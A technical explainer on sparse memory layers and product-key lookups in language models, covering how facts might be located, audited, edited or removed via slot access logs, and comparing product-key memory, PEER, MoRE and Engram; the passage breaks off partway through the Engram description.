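# Sparse memory layers and product-key lookups as inspectable stores of factual knowledge

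## What it means for a model's stored knowledge to be inspectable

A large language model answers many factual questions from its parameters alone, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Asked where Marie Curie was born, it will usually answer "Warsaw" without consulting a document, but nobody can point to that fact in the parameters as they could to a row in a database. A memory layer puts part of a model's parameters into a large table of numbered entries and reads only a few entries for each piece of text. By logging which entries the model reads, engineers might be able to find, check, correct or delete a fact. How well this works depends largely on what counts as finding or deleting a fact.

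### The dense layer and its key-value reading

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. For each token, the model carries a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that every block updates. Inside a block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, so the hidden state at "Curie" can include information from "Marie". A feed-forward layer then processes each token's hidden state separately. Both layers add their output to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*), so they are an obvious place to look for facts.

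The standard feed-forward layer is dense: every weight takes part in processing every token. It consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. Leaving out constant terms, one can write it as a sum over $m$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state after normalisation. Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with its input vector $k_i$ to get a single number, then adds its output vector $v_i$, multiplied by that number, to the result. In older models $f$ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Newer models mostly use a gated variant called SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, $u_i$ and $g_i$, and its coefficient is the product $(x\cdot u_i)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g_i)$, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The layer's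 output is still a weighted sum of output vectors.

That sum resembles a lookup, and Geva and colleagues proposed treating it as one, with the input vectors as keys, the output vectors as values, and each coefficient as the weight on its value. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training snippets with the highest coefficients and asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns shared by at least three snippets. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the upper layers, the output vectors also carried some information about the next word in such snippets. The word ranked highest by the output vector matched the actual next word for about 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

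The same experiments show why this reading doesn't make facts easy to find. Each neuron responded to 3.6 patterns on average. One in the fifth layer responded to text ending in "press", whether it meant pressing a button or a press conference, and also to text about news in general. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least roughly 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. On this picture, "Warsaw" results from hundreds of small contributions per layer, most from neurons that also respond to sentences about other things.

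Newer models don't look any easier to inspect. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out that gated layers produce no exact zeros, so there is no natural cutoff between active and inactive neurons. They set one by dropping the smallest coefficients until accuracy fell by 1%. This removed 52% of the 14,336 neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and 74% of the 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B, leaving roughly 6,900 and 5,600 neurons per layer for each token. Better pruning would probably lower these counts, since Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity figures as lower bounds, but the counts would have to fall a very long way to make inspection practical. When Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the ten largest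 coefficients in a middle layer, these accounted for 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ye and colleagues also had one annotator, a member of the team, examine 50 random neurons from Gemma 2 2B, each with its ten strongest text examples. The annotator could not interpret 36 of them. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding of a pattern for every neuron, but that finding used a lenient standard of three snippets out of 25, and this one rests on one person's judgement of only 50 neurons. The result was similar for *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's output in terms of more numerous and rarer features, with 35 of 50 features uninterpretable.

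It is less clear why neurons mix unrelated material. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) relays one hypothesis, that functions like ReLU retrieve imprecisely, which makes a network more likely to store several unrelated facts under the same keys. *MemoryLLM* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that to learn what a dense key responds to, a researcher has to run a large body of text through the model and then search the recorded activations, which depend on context as well as on the current word.

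There is evidence that some single neurons in dense layers also control recall about a particular entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond steadily to one person or place across many prompts. For each of 200 popular entities, they took the steadiest neuron in Qwen2.5-7B and multiplied its activation by a negative number. For 131 of the 200, the model lost much of its recall about that entity but otherwise worked normally. When they set the Barack Obama neuron to −3 times its usual activation, the recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other six models, however. The neurons also correspond to entities rather than individual facts, so suppressing Obama's neuron damages recall of his birthplace, spouse and party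 together. Some entities even share a neuron, as Madrid does with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy.

### Reading a few rows of a table

A memory layer keeps the keys and values but changes how many of them take part. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, start from the observation that much of what a language model has to learn consists of simple associations, such as celebrities' birthdays and the capitals of countries, for which a lookup table is a more natural device than a stack of matrix multiplications. They replace the dense layer in one or a few blocks with a table of $N$ slots, each with a trainable key and a trainable value. The layer turns the hidden state into a query $q$, finds the $k$ slots whose keys match it best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

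$$y=\sum_{i\in I} s_i\,v_i,\qquad I=\text{the } k \text{ best-matching slots for } q,\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q)$$

$K_I$ contains the keys of the chosen slots, and softmax turns their match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Slots outside $I$ contribute nothing. Searching millions of slots for the best matches would be slow, but a technique called product keys makes it fast.

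*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose memory table has a million slots. The model makes four independent queries per token, one for each head, and each query reads 32 slots. A token therefore reads at most 128 slots, or about one in 8,000. The paper reports 32,768 active parameters, compared with 50 million in the dense layer that was removed. That figure covers only one head's 32 reads. All four heads together use at most 131,072 parameters, which is still under 0.3% of the dense layer.

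Logging which memory slots a model reads takes very little code. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) attaches a hook to the table of values that counts how often the model retrieves each slot in a batch of text. An equivalent record for a dense layer would list thousands of nonzero coefficients per token, and any cut-off for which ones to count would be arbitrary. But reads from a memory layer still depend on context, as they do in a dense layer. The layer computes its query from the hidden state, which by the middle of the model contains information from the surrounding sentence, so the same name can retrieve different slots in different sentences.

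### When a fact counts as stored somewhere

A slot's value is a vector of a thousand or so numbers, so one can't read "Warsaw" in it directly. The claim that a model stores Curie's birthplace in particular slots therefore needs a test based on observable evidence. A workable test requires that the model correctly answer paraphrased questions about her birthplace and that changing the parameters in those slots change its answers.

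Paraphrase matters because a model may complete "Marie Curie was born in" from a memorised sentence and fail on "Which city was the birthplace of the physicist who discovered polonium?" Changing the parameters said to store a fact must also change the model's answers about it, because the model may read a slot that doesn't hold the fact. A slot that it reads whenever a sentence contains "born in" will appear in the log for every birthplace question, including Curie's, without holding anything about her. The set of parameters must also be small, and changing it must leave other answers alone. Otherwise the whole model would count as the place where it stores Curie's birthplace.

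The definition still admits some cases one might want to exclude. The Obama neuron passes the causal condition, but Yona and colleagues don't think it contains Obama's biography. They describe such neurons as access points to circuits spread over the rest of the network. Consistent with this, their second experiment replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, "X", and activated the entity's neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could already answer with the name present, the correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, against 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. (They tuned the activation strength for each entity, which inflates the 63%.) One neuron was enough to retrieve facts that were evidently stored elsewhere, and a memory slot could work the same way.

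A negative result is ambiguous too. If an engineer blanks a slot and the model still answers "Warsaw", the slot may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may hold a second copy of the fact. Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer in only one of 22 blocks, so the fact could also be stored in the 21 remaining dense layers.

### Four tasks and how to tell that they succeeded

People who want inspectable knowledge usually want to do one of four things with it.

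| Task | What it should deliver | Test of success, for Curie's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | A small set of slots that causally carry the fact | Switching these slots off spoils the answer in every wording; switching off as many other slots does not; other people's birthplaces survive |
| Auditing | A statement of what a given slot does | The statement predicts, on new text, when the model reads the slot and how the slot's value shifts the output |
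| Editing | A different answer | The model gives the new city under rephrasing and answers unrelated questions as before |
| Removing | No recoverable answer | Neither rephrased questions nor light retraining bring "Warsaw" back |

The locating test depends mostly on the comparison with other slots, because switching off any sizeable part of a model can spoil an answer simply by damaging the model. Yona and colleagues therefore checked a second entity each time and tested the wrong neuron as well as the right one.

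Auditing also needs a baseline. Ye and colleagues used an automatic version of the test, in which a language model summarises the texts that activate a neuron, then uses the summary to predict whether the neuron activates on held-out text. Gemma's dense neurons scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect, while neurons in an untrained, randomly initialised network scored 0.68. A plausible description that gets most predictions right may therefore provide very little evidence about what the neuron learned in training.

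Editing has the most settled tests, because researchers have been rewriting facts in dense layers for years. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the usual ones: efficacy (the new answer appears), generalisation (it also appears under paraphrase) and specificity (neighbouring facts don't change). They argue that a finite list of neighbouring facts misses a lot, so they add another check. They add random noise to the prompt's internal representation, which produces inputs close to the edited fact that match no actual sentence, and compare the model's final hidden state before and after the edit. AlphaEdit, a method for dense layers, scored 99.6 on efficacy and 95.1 on generalisation in GPT-2 XL, and specificity fell only from 78.7 to 70.1, but the similarity of the hidden states dropped from 100 to 67.7. This drop doesn't prove damage, because a shifted hidden state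 need not produce a wrong answer, but it suggests that passing the ordinary specificity test is weaker evidence than it seems.

Removal is the hardest of the four to verify, because it means that nothing a determined person might try can recover the fact. Suppression is easy to mistake for removal. A model with the Obama neuron turned down responds as if the facts about Obama were gone, but they return when the neuron is turned back up. Retraining can test whether information remains. If a few steps on related material restore "Warsaw" much faster than a model never trained on the fact could learn it, the information was still there. That never-trained model is also the right baseline for guessing, since Warsaw is a plausible first guess given that Curie was Polish, even after her birthplace has been deleted.

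### Sparse access, sparse storage and interpretability

Optimistic accounts of memory layers often conflate three properties. *Sparse access* means that the model reads few slots per token. *Sparse storage* means that few slots carry any one fact. *Interpretability* means that a slot has a meaning a person can state. The architecture guarantees sparse access, since the lookup returns only $k$ slots per head, but it doesn't guarantee sparse storage or interpretability.

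For a twelve-token question about Curie's birthplace, at 128 reads per token, the log lists up to 1,536 reads and doesn't mark which ones matter for the answer. Lin and colleagues suggest that some slots serve general purposes, such as predicting sentence structure or broad features of the subject area. When they trained every slot that a batch of new text had touched, the model still lost earlier abilities, as one would expect if many of those slots also served other purposes. They got better results by training only the 500 slots most specific to each batch, which consisted of paraphrases of a single fact. That is a sparse update to a million slots, but they chose the number 500, so it doesn't establish how many slots the fact occupies afterwards.

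A model can store a fact in a few slots without those slots being interpretable. Three slots might together store both Curie's birthplace and the chemical symbol for tin. An auditor could locate the birthplace but would struggle to describe what any of the three slots represents, and blanking them to remove the birthplace would also remove the symbol for tin. Slots can also be interpretable when a fact is spread across many of them. A slot that clearly represents "European capitals" might contribute to the answer "Warsaw" while hundreds of others together contribute far more.

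Using fewer units per token does not by itself seem to make each unit easier to interpret. When Ye and colleagues restricted Gemma's dense layer to its ten largest coefficients per token, the annotator still found 32 of 50 neurons uninterpretable, compared with 36 without the restriction. That layer had been trained without the limit, however. A memory layer is trained with its limit from the start, so its units might be organised differently. Testing this would require measurements on memory layers themselves.

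## How product-key lookup picks a few slots out of a million

Any measurement on a memory layer starts from a list of the slots the layer read. A search procedure called product-key lookup produces that list. How this search works determines which slots can appear together in a log, and which parameters an engineer can change without affecting other slots.

The simplest way to find the best-matching slots is to compare the query with every key. For a million keys of 512 numbers each, that takes about 537 million multiplications per head for every token, roughly ten times what a dense layer with 50 million weights needs. Approximate search is faster, but, as Berges and colleagues note, training keeps changing the keys, so engineers would have to keep rebuilding the search index. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by giving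 the keys a structure that makes exact search fast.

### Two short lists in place of a million keys

Product-key lookup uses two lists of half-keys, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and $c'_1,\dots,c'_n$. Joining $c_i$ to $c'_j$ gives the key of slot $(i,j)$. The slots form a square grid in which every slot in row $i$ shares the half-key $c_i$ and every slot in column $j$ shares $c'_j$. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give $1{,}024^2=1{,}048{,}576$ slots. The layer doesn't need to write out the full keys, but it stores a separate value for each slot.

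A log usually identifies a slot by a single number. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (Huang, Min et al., 2024) gives this number as $n\times i+j$, so dividing it by $n$ gives the row $i$, with the column $j$ as the remainder. In a grid 1,024 slots wide, counting from zero, slot 300,000 is in row 292 and column 992.

For each token, the lookup runs as follows:

1. A small query network, often a single matrix, turns the hidden state into a query $q$ of 512 numbers. The layer cuts $q$ into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$.
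2. The layer compares $q_1$ with every row half-key and $q_2$ with every column half-key. This gives half-scores $a_i=q_1\cdot c_i$ and $b_j=q_2\cdot c'_j$, and the layer keeps the $k$ highest in each list.
3. It adds each surviving $a_i$ to each surviving $b_j$, which gives $k^2$ candidate slots.
4. It keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest sums and applies softmax to turn those sums into weights.
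5. It multiplies the value of each chosen slot by its weight and adds up the results.

The sums in step 3 are exact match scores, because the inner product of two joined vectors equals the sum of the inner products of their halves:

$$q\cdot(c_i,c'_j)=q_1\cdot c_i+q_2\cdot c'_j=a_i+b_j$$

Here is a three-by-three grid with $k=2$. The half-scores are in the margins and the full scores are in the cells.

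| | Column 1 (0.8) | Column 2 (0.7) | Column 3 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (0.9)** | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| **Row 2 (0.5)** | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Row 3 (0.1)** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Row 3 and column 3 drop out in step 2, which leaves four candidates. The two highest sums are 1.7 and 1.6, so the layer reads slots $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Their weights are $e^{1.7}/(e^{1.7}+e^{1.6})\approx 0.525$ and $0.475$, and the output is $0.525\,v_{1,1}+0.475\,v_{1,2}$.

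### Why the shortcut loses nothing

Step 2 discards most of the grid before the layer computes any full scores, but it never discards a slot that belongs in the top $k$. If slot $(i,j)$ lies in a row whose half-key is not among the $k$ best, then at least $k$ other rows have higher half-scores. Pairing each of those rows with column $j$ gives at least $k$ slots that score higher than $(i,j)$, so $(i,j)$ is not in the top $k$. The same argument applies to columns. (If scores tie, the layer may return either slot, but the scores it returns are still the highest.) In the example, slot $(3,1)$ scores 0.9, which is lower than the scores of both $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$.

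With 1,024 half-keys per list, step 2 takes $2\times 1{,}024\times 256=524{,}288$ multiplications, which is 1,024 times fewer than flat search. Step 3 needs one addition for each candidate, or 1,024 additions when $k=32$. The measured speed-up was smaller because the rest of the model also takes time. Lample and colleagues' six-layer test model with a million slots processed 35,700 words per second with product keys and 1,200 with flat keys. With product keys, the speed was almost the same at 16,000 slots as at a million, because it depends mainly on how many values the layer reads.

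*Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* puts the table of half-keys at under 0.3% of the size of the value table, so nearly all of the layer's capacity is in the values.

With exact search, the slots a layer reads depend only on the model's parameters and the input, so an inspector doesn't need to know the state of a separate index. Some later designs gave up exact search. Huang and colleagues replaced the simple sum with a score that mixes several half-scores per row and column through a small learned matrix. No two-step search finds the best slots under that score exactly, so they pick candidates with a simplified version and rank only those with the full one. *UltraMemV2* (2025) also uses this kind of scoring. A log can still correctly record what such a layer read, but the search may have missed a slot with a higher score. The new scoring improved prediction only slightly,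 lowering validation loss from 2.772 to 2.764 in a 151-million-parameter model.

### Heads and idle slots

In the 2019 design, each head has its own query network and its own two lists of half-keys, but all heads read the same table of values, and the layer adds up their outputs. The main experiments used four heads with 32 slots each, and Lample and colleagues saw very little overlap between the slots that different heads selected for the same token. With four heads, each slot has four keys, one per head, and two heads might read it in quite different circumstances. An access log that omits the head number would not distinguish those circumstances.

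Not every slot gets used. Training adjusts a value only when the layer reads it, so a slot that no query ever selects keeps its random starting value. Lample and colleagues measured this in two ways. *Usage* is the share of slots that receive any weight while the model processes a test set, in their case 5,000 news articles. Since usage counts a slot read once the same as a slot read constantly, they also computed how far the weights were from an even spread:

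$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\log z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of all weight that went to slot $i$. The measure is zero if every slot gets an equal share and rises as the weight concentrates on fewer slots.

The table below gives their usage figures for six-layer models. The numbers in brackets are perplexities, which are lower when a model predicts text better. A model without a memory layer had a perplexity of 23.0.

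| Slots | Flat keys | Product keys, no batch normalisation | Product keys, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 19.6% (23.2) | 100% (22.8) | 100% (23.0) |
| 65k | 13.6% (22.6) | 99.0% (21.7) | 100% (21.9) |
| 147k | 10.1% (22.1) | 83.8% (20.9) | 99.6% (20.7) |
| 262k | not run | 64.4% (20.5) | 97.9% (19.8) |
| 590k | not run | 38.0% (20.0) | 90.3% (18.7) |
| 1M | not run | 25.8% (19.8) | 80.3% (18.0) |

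Batch normalisation rescales the components of the query so that they all have a similar average and spread across a batch of text. The half-keys start out scattered fairly evenly, and rescaling helps the queries reach more of them. In a memory with a million slots, it raised the share of slots used from 25.8% to 80.3%.

The flat-key results are not labelled as with or without batch normalisation, so the gap between 10.1% and 99.6% at 147,000 slots might reflect both normalisation and key structure. Most of it must come from key structure, because product keys reached 83.8% even without normalisation. This is probably because shared half-keys keep being trained whenever the layer reads any slot in their row or column. A flat key that no query selects gets no training, so it has little chance of coming into use later.

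A memory can also have high usage but spread its weight unevenly across the slots. When Lample and colleagues put a 262,000-slot memory in the model's first layer, usage was 100%, but the divergence was 2.23. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over 11% of the slots. Perplexity was 21.5, the worst of any position. In the fifth layer, usage was slightly lower, at 97.9%, but the divergence was 0.68, equivalent to an even spread over 51% of the slots, and perplexity was 19.8.

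Uneven use is still a problem in newer designs. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a memory whose keys and values keep changing as the model reads a document. The layers read 8 of 262,144 slots per token, so 32,768 tokens produce just enough reads to touch every slot once. In stretches of that length from long web documents, the layers touched 28.4% of slots, whereas random reads would have touched about 63%. Without a training term that rewards even use, they touched 8.0%.

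The 2019 million-slot model left about 207,000 slots unread on the test articles, even with batch normalisation. Changing their values would not have affected how the model processed those articles. But these slots aren't necessarily empty, since text on other subjects might retrieve them.

### A shared pool and a gate

Berges and colleagues kept the product-key search, but their improved design replaces the dense layer in three blocks instead of one. All three memory layers share a single pool of memory parameters. With 1,024 half-keys per list, the pool has about a million values, the same number a single memory layer would have.

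Because the memory layers share the same slots, adding more layers doesn't add slots. With one memory layer, at layer 12, the model's average loss was 2.11. With three, at layers 4, 12 and 20, it was 2.06, and the loss on answers to trivia questions fell from 8.34 to 7.20. With six, the average loss rose back to 2.11, presumably because each memory layer replaces a dense layer that the model also needs.

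Their second change comes after the read. The older layer adds the weighted sum of values, $y$, directly to the hidden state. The newer one first passes it through a gate and a projection:

$$\mathrm{output}=W_2^{\top}\big(y\odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^{\top}x)\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices, $x$ is the layer's input, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^{\top}x)$, contains one number for each component of $y$, which can enlarge that component or shrink it to nearly nothing. It can also reverse the component's sign, because SiLU falls to about −0.28 for some negative inputs. The projection $W_2$ mixes the gated components into a vector with the same dimension as the hidden state. Lin and colleagues use the same gated read in their model.

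The gate makes it harder to say what a slot's value means. Suppose a value is $(2, 1)$. A gate of $(1, 0.1)$ turns it into $(2, 0.1)$, and a gate of $(-0.2, 1)$ turns it into $(-0.4, 1)$. The same slot could therefore push the model towards a word in one sentence and away from it in another. Geva and colleagues could rank the words that a dense neuron's output vector favours, but a gated slot has no single output vector because its output depends on the gate at each token.

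The contribution of a slot to a particular read is still easy to calculate. For any one token, the gate is fixed, and both remaining operations are linear. If slot $i$ has weight $s_i$, it contributes

$$s_i\,W_2^{\top}\big(v_i\odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^{\top}x)\big)$$

and the contributions of all the slots add up exactly to the layer's output. An inspector who wants to use this has to save the gate, or the input $x$, along with the slot numbers and weights. Later layers then process the output further, so a large contribution at this point does not guarantee a large effect on the answer.

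A model built for inspection might do without some of these features. When Berges and colleagues compared gating variants, the overall loss was 2.11 with and without the gate, although they found that the nonlinear gate consistently improved results and adopted it. Going from three memory layers to one more clearly hurts performance, as the trivia losses above show, but it means that each slot serves only one layer. With a shared pool, layer 4 might use a slot to recognise a name while layer 20 uses the same slot to help produce a date. Berges and colleagues did not report how often different layers read the same slot, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. At a minimum, the log needs to record the layer number.

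Huang and colleagues share values in another way. They pass each stored value through four different matrices to create four virtual slots, then shuffle them across the grid. The four slots may appear in the log under unrelated numbers, so an inspector could easily miss that changing the stored value changes all of them.

### Reading the log

An access log records exact slot numbers and weights, but these can be misread, partly because the weights are relative. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score in the worked example would still give weights of 0.525 and 0.475. The layer always reads $k$ slots per head, whether the token is a comma or "Curie", so a slot can receive a large weight only because the others matched even less well.

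Saving the raw scores helps with this, but Zhao and Jones point out that lengthening a key can raise its inner product with a query without bringing it any closer to the query. Normalising the queries and keys limits this effect. Huang and colleagues do so as standard, while Berges and colleagues do it only when training becomes unstable. Berges and colleagues also tried adding one fixed slot to every read as an anchor that might have absorbed weight when nothing else matched well. It brought minor gains but slowed training, and they left it out.

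The grid also restricts which slots can be selected together. Huang and colleagues observe that the second-best slot must share a row or column with the best one. The argument extends to any rank. If a slot's row ranks $r$-th among the rows and its column ranks $t$-th among the columns, every slot whose row ranks $r$ or better and whose column ranks $t$ or better scores at least as high. There are $r\times t$ such slots, including the slot itself, so, ties aside, it can enter the top $k$ only if $r\times t\le k$. For $k=32$, only 119 of the 1,024 candidates can be selected, and they form a cross around the best slot.

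Zhao and Jones published a log that shows this pattern. They hid six-digit numbers in a text of about 4,000 tokens, asked their model for one of them, and listed the slots it read while producing each digit. For the second digit, all eight slot numbers in the upper memory layer leave a remainder of 396 when divided by 512, the width of the grid, so the slots are in one column. Five of them held the correct digit from the correct place in the text. The other three held material from elsewhere, including digits from two of the other numbers. In the lower memory layer, the eight slots are all in row 52 or column 133.

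Their memory stores new text as it reads, so they could label what each slot held. A slot filled by ordinary training has no such label, but the geometry of the lookup is the same. A slot may appear in the log mainly because one of its half-keys matched extremely well, and every other slot in its row or column shares that half-key. A read is therefore weaker evidence that the slot holds the fact than it would be if each slot had an independent key.

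### Changing one slot at a time

Suppose an engineer wants slot $(i,j)$ to respond to a new kind of question. Moving the row half-key $c_i$ towards the new query would raise the slot's score, but it would also raise the scores of the other 1,023 slots in the row by the same amount. Some of these would then enter the top $k$ and push out slots that the model needs. Moving the column half-key would cause the same problem in the column. Every parameter that controls when the layer reads a slot also affects other slots.

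Edits therefore have to go to the values. Lin and colleagues update only the values of the slots they select. Editing a value changes what the layer retrieves from a slot, but not which slots that layer selects for a given query. An edit can therefore work for one wording of a question and have no effect on another wording that doesn't retrieve the edited slots. It also affects every head and memory layer that reads the edited value, even when the read is unrelated to the fact in question.

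An engineer can switch off a slot in two ways, which give different results. Setting the value of slot $(1,1)$ in the worked example to zero leaves its weight in place, so the output becomes $0.475\,v_{1,2}$. Barring the slot from the lookup lets the next-best slot, $(2,1)$, replace it, and the softmax then gives $0.574\,v_{1,2}+0.426\,v_{2,1}$. Zeroing the value measures what the model loses without that slot's contribution. Barring the slot also adds the effect of the replacement, which might hold a second copy of the same fact or something unrelated that spoils the answer.

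## Choosing what a slot holds: vectors, tiny experts or hashed phrases

A slot in a product-key memory holds only a value vector, so an experiment that zeroes the vector removes everything the slot stores. Researchers have since built tables whose entries compute a small function of the input, and tables in which a fixed formula assigns rows to short phrases. The choice of design affects how much an engineer can learn from an access log and how much of the table they can change without side effects.

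### A fixed vector

In the 2019 version of product-key memory, each read of slot $i$ adds $s_i v_i$ to the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so the slot pushes the hidden state in the same direction on every read, and only the size of the push changes. An inspector can work out once which words $v_i$ favours, and the answer holds for every later read by that layer. Slot numbers and weights are also enough to rebuild the layer's output from the table. (The gate that Berges and colleagues added later gives up both properties.)

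The drawback of a plain vector is that it has no activation condition of its own, so the layer adds it even when the slot reached the top $k$ because of a high score on just one half-key.

### A neuron that the model looks up

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain a number of separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, shrank each expert to a single hidden neuron and used product keys as the router. The resulting layer, PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), has a pool of 1,048,576 tiny experts. Expert $i$ computes

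$$e_i(x)=\sigma(u_i^{\top}x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are trained vectors, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU or its smooth relative GELU. The layer multiplies each retrieved expert's output by its softmax weight and adds the results.

Suppose that each of $h$ heads retrieves just one expert. Softmax over a single score is always 1, so the weights drop out:

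$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sigma(u_i^{\top}x)\,v_i$$

This is the formula for a dense layer with $h$ neurons, but PEER selects neurons for each token from a pool of a million instead of using the same ones every time. In He's main experiments, eight heads retrieved 16 experts each, so each token used 128 neurons, each with its own softmax weight.

An expert's contribution depends on the input as well as on the retrieval. An expert with $u=(1,-1)$ and ReLU contributes $2v$ times its softmax weight for the input $(3,1)$ but nothing for $(1,3)$, although the log records a read in both cases. With GELU, $\sigma$ can fall to about −0.17, so the same expert can also contribute a small negative multiple of $v$. A useful log therefore has to include $\sigma(u_i^{\top}x)$ for every read. This adds one number per read, whereas the gate in Berges and colleagues' design has one number for every component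 of the value.

In return, an engineer gets a control that product-key memory lacks. Every half-key affects a whole row or column of slots, but $u_i$ belongs to one expert. An engineer could adjust it so that the expert contributes nothing on inputs where its output is unwanted, without changing any other expert. This can only narrow the expert's effect, because the half-keys still determine which inputs retrieve it. "Mixture of A Million Experts" tested PEER on language modelling rather than editing, so this benefit is inferred from the design and still needs to be tested.

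PEER's log is simpler in one respect, because all heads share the same half-keys. Each expert therefore has a single key, while a slot in the 2019 memory has a different key for each head.

### PEER's results

He trained models with equal amounts of compute, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), and replaced the dense layer in the middle block with each alternative. For each design, He then took the model size that worked best at that budget. These are the perplexities on C4, a collection of web text:

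| Layer in the middle block | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| 128 full-sized experts | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

PEER also had the lowest perplexity on the four other text collections He tried. But the comparison with product-key memory does not isolate the effect of using neurons. Both tables had 1,048,576 entries, and both models read 256 vectors per token: product-key memory read 256 values, and PEER read 128 pairs of $u_i$ and $v_i$. Because each PEER entry holds two vectors instead of one, its table is about twice as large for a given model width, and some of its advantage may come from size.

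The results are also from 2024 and from small training runs. The 2026 models described below have 3.8 billion active parameters and were trained on 262 billion tokens. That took roughly 300 times the compute of He's larger budget, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

On the C4 validation set, a model with a million experts used 99.8% of them without batch normalisation and 100% with it. Batch normalisation also reduced the divergence from even use from 1.52 to 1.06, which is equivalent to spreading the load evenly over 35% of the experts instead of 22%. Lample and colleagues' million-slot memory reached 80.3% usage with the same number of reads per token, but they used different test text, so the gap may not be due to the design.

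He also varied the number of experts retrieved per token from 32 to 512. Retrieving more experts generally improved predictions, with diminishing gains. A developer who cares only about quality will therefore tend to choose a higher number, which makes the log longer.

### Experts without a grid

Models that use equal FLOPs can still differ in running time. PEER fetches many small pieces from scattered places in memory, and He notes that an efficient version may need hardware-specific code. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) report in *MoRE* that their design takes much less time than PEER at matched active FLOPs.

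MoRE drops product keys. A standard router compares the hidden state, a vector of $h$ numbers, with a vector for each of $M$ experts, which takes $Mh$ multiplications. MoRE first compresses the hidden state to $r$ numbers and compares those with a short vector for each expert, which takes $(M+h)r$ multiplications. With $h=2{,}048$ and $r=16$, this allows roughly 128 times as many experts for the same active compute. Wong and colleagues also wrote code that holds the scores in fast on-chip memory and keeps only the highest.

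The main quality comparison for MoRE is with standard mixture-of-experts models rather than PEER. At equal active FLOPs, MoRE answered factual questions better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and did about equally well on reasoning. It also memorised more entries in an artificial phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. These results make MoRE a credible way to run many small experts quickly, but they don't establish that it would reach lower perplexity than PEER.

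Each MoRE expert has its own routing vector, which is the more interesting difference for an inspector. An engineer could change when the model retrieves one expert without changing the scores of a thousand others. MoRE also removes the grid's restriction on which slots can be selected together. Wong and colleagues prove that some low-rank router can select every possible set of $k$ experts, with $r$ growing only logarithmically in $M$ for fixed $k$. Their proof constructs such a router but does not guarantee that training will find one.

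MoRE's experts can be larger than PEER's. In one of the phone-book experiments, each MoRE expert had eight neurons, so a log entry would cover eight neurons that may do unrelated things.

### Addresses computed from the text

PEER and MoRE both choose experts using the hidden state, as product-key memory does. Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, chooses rows using only the text. It adds a table of n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, to an otherwise ordinary mixture-of-experts model. At each token, it works as follows:

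1. It normalises the tokens by giving the same ID to variants that differ only in capitalisation, a leading space or similar details. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two and the last three normalised IDs.
3. For each of these n-grams, eight hash heads each apply a different fixed arithmetic formula to get a row number, and each head reads that row from its own table.
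4. It joins all the rows into one vector $e$, and two trained matrices turn $e$ into a key $W_K e$ and a value $W_V e$.
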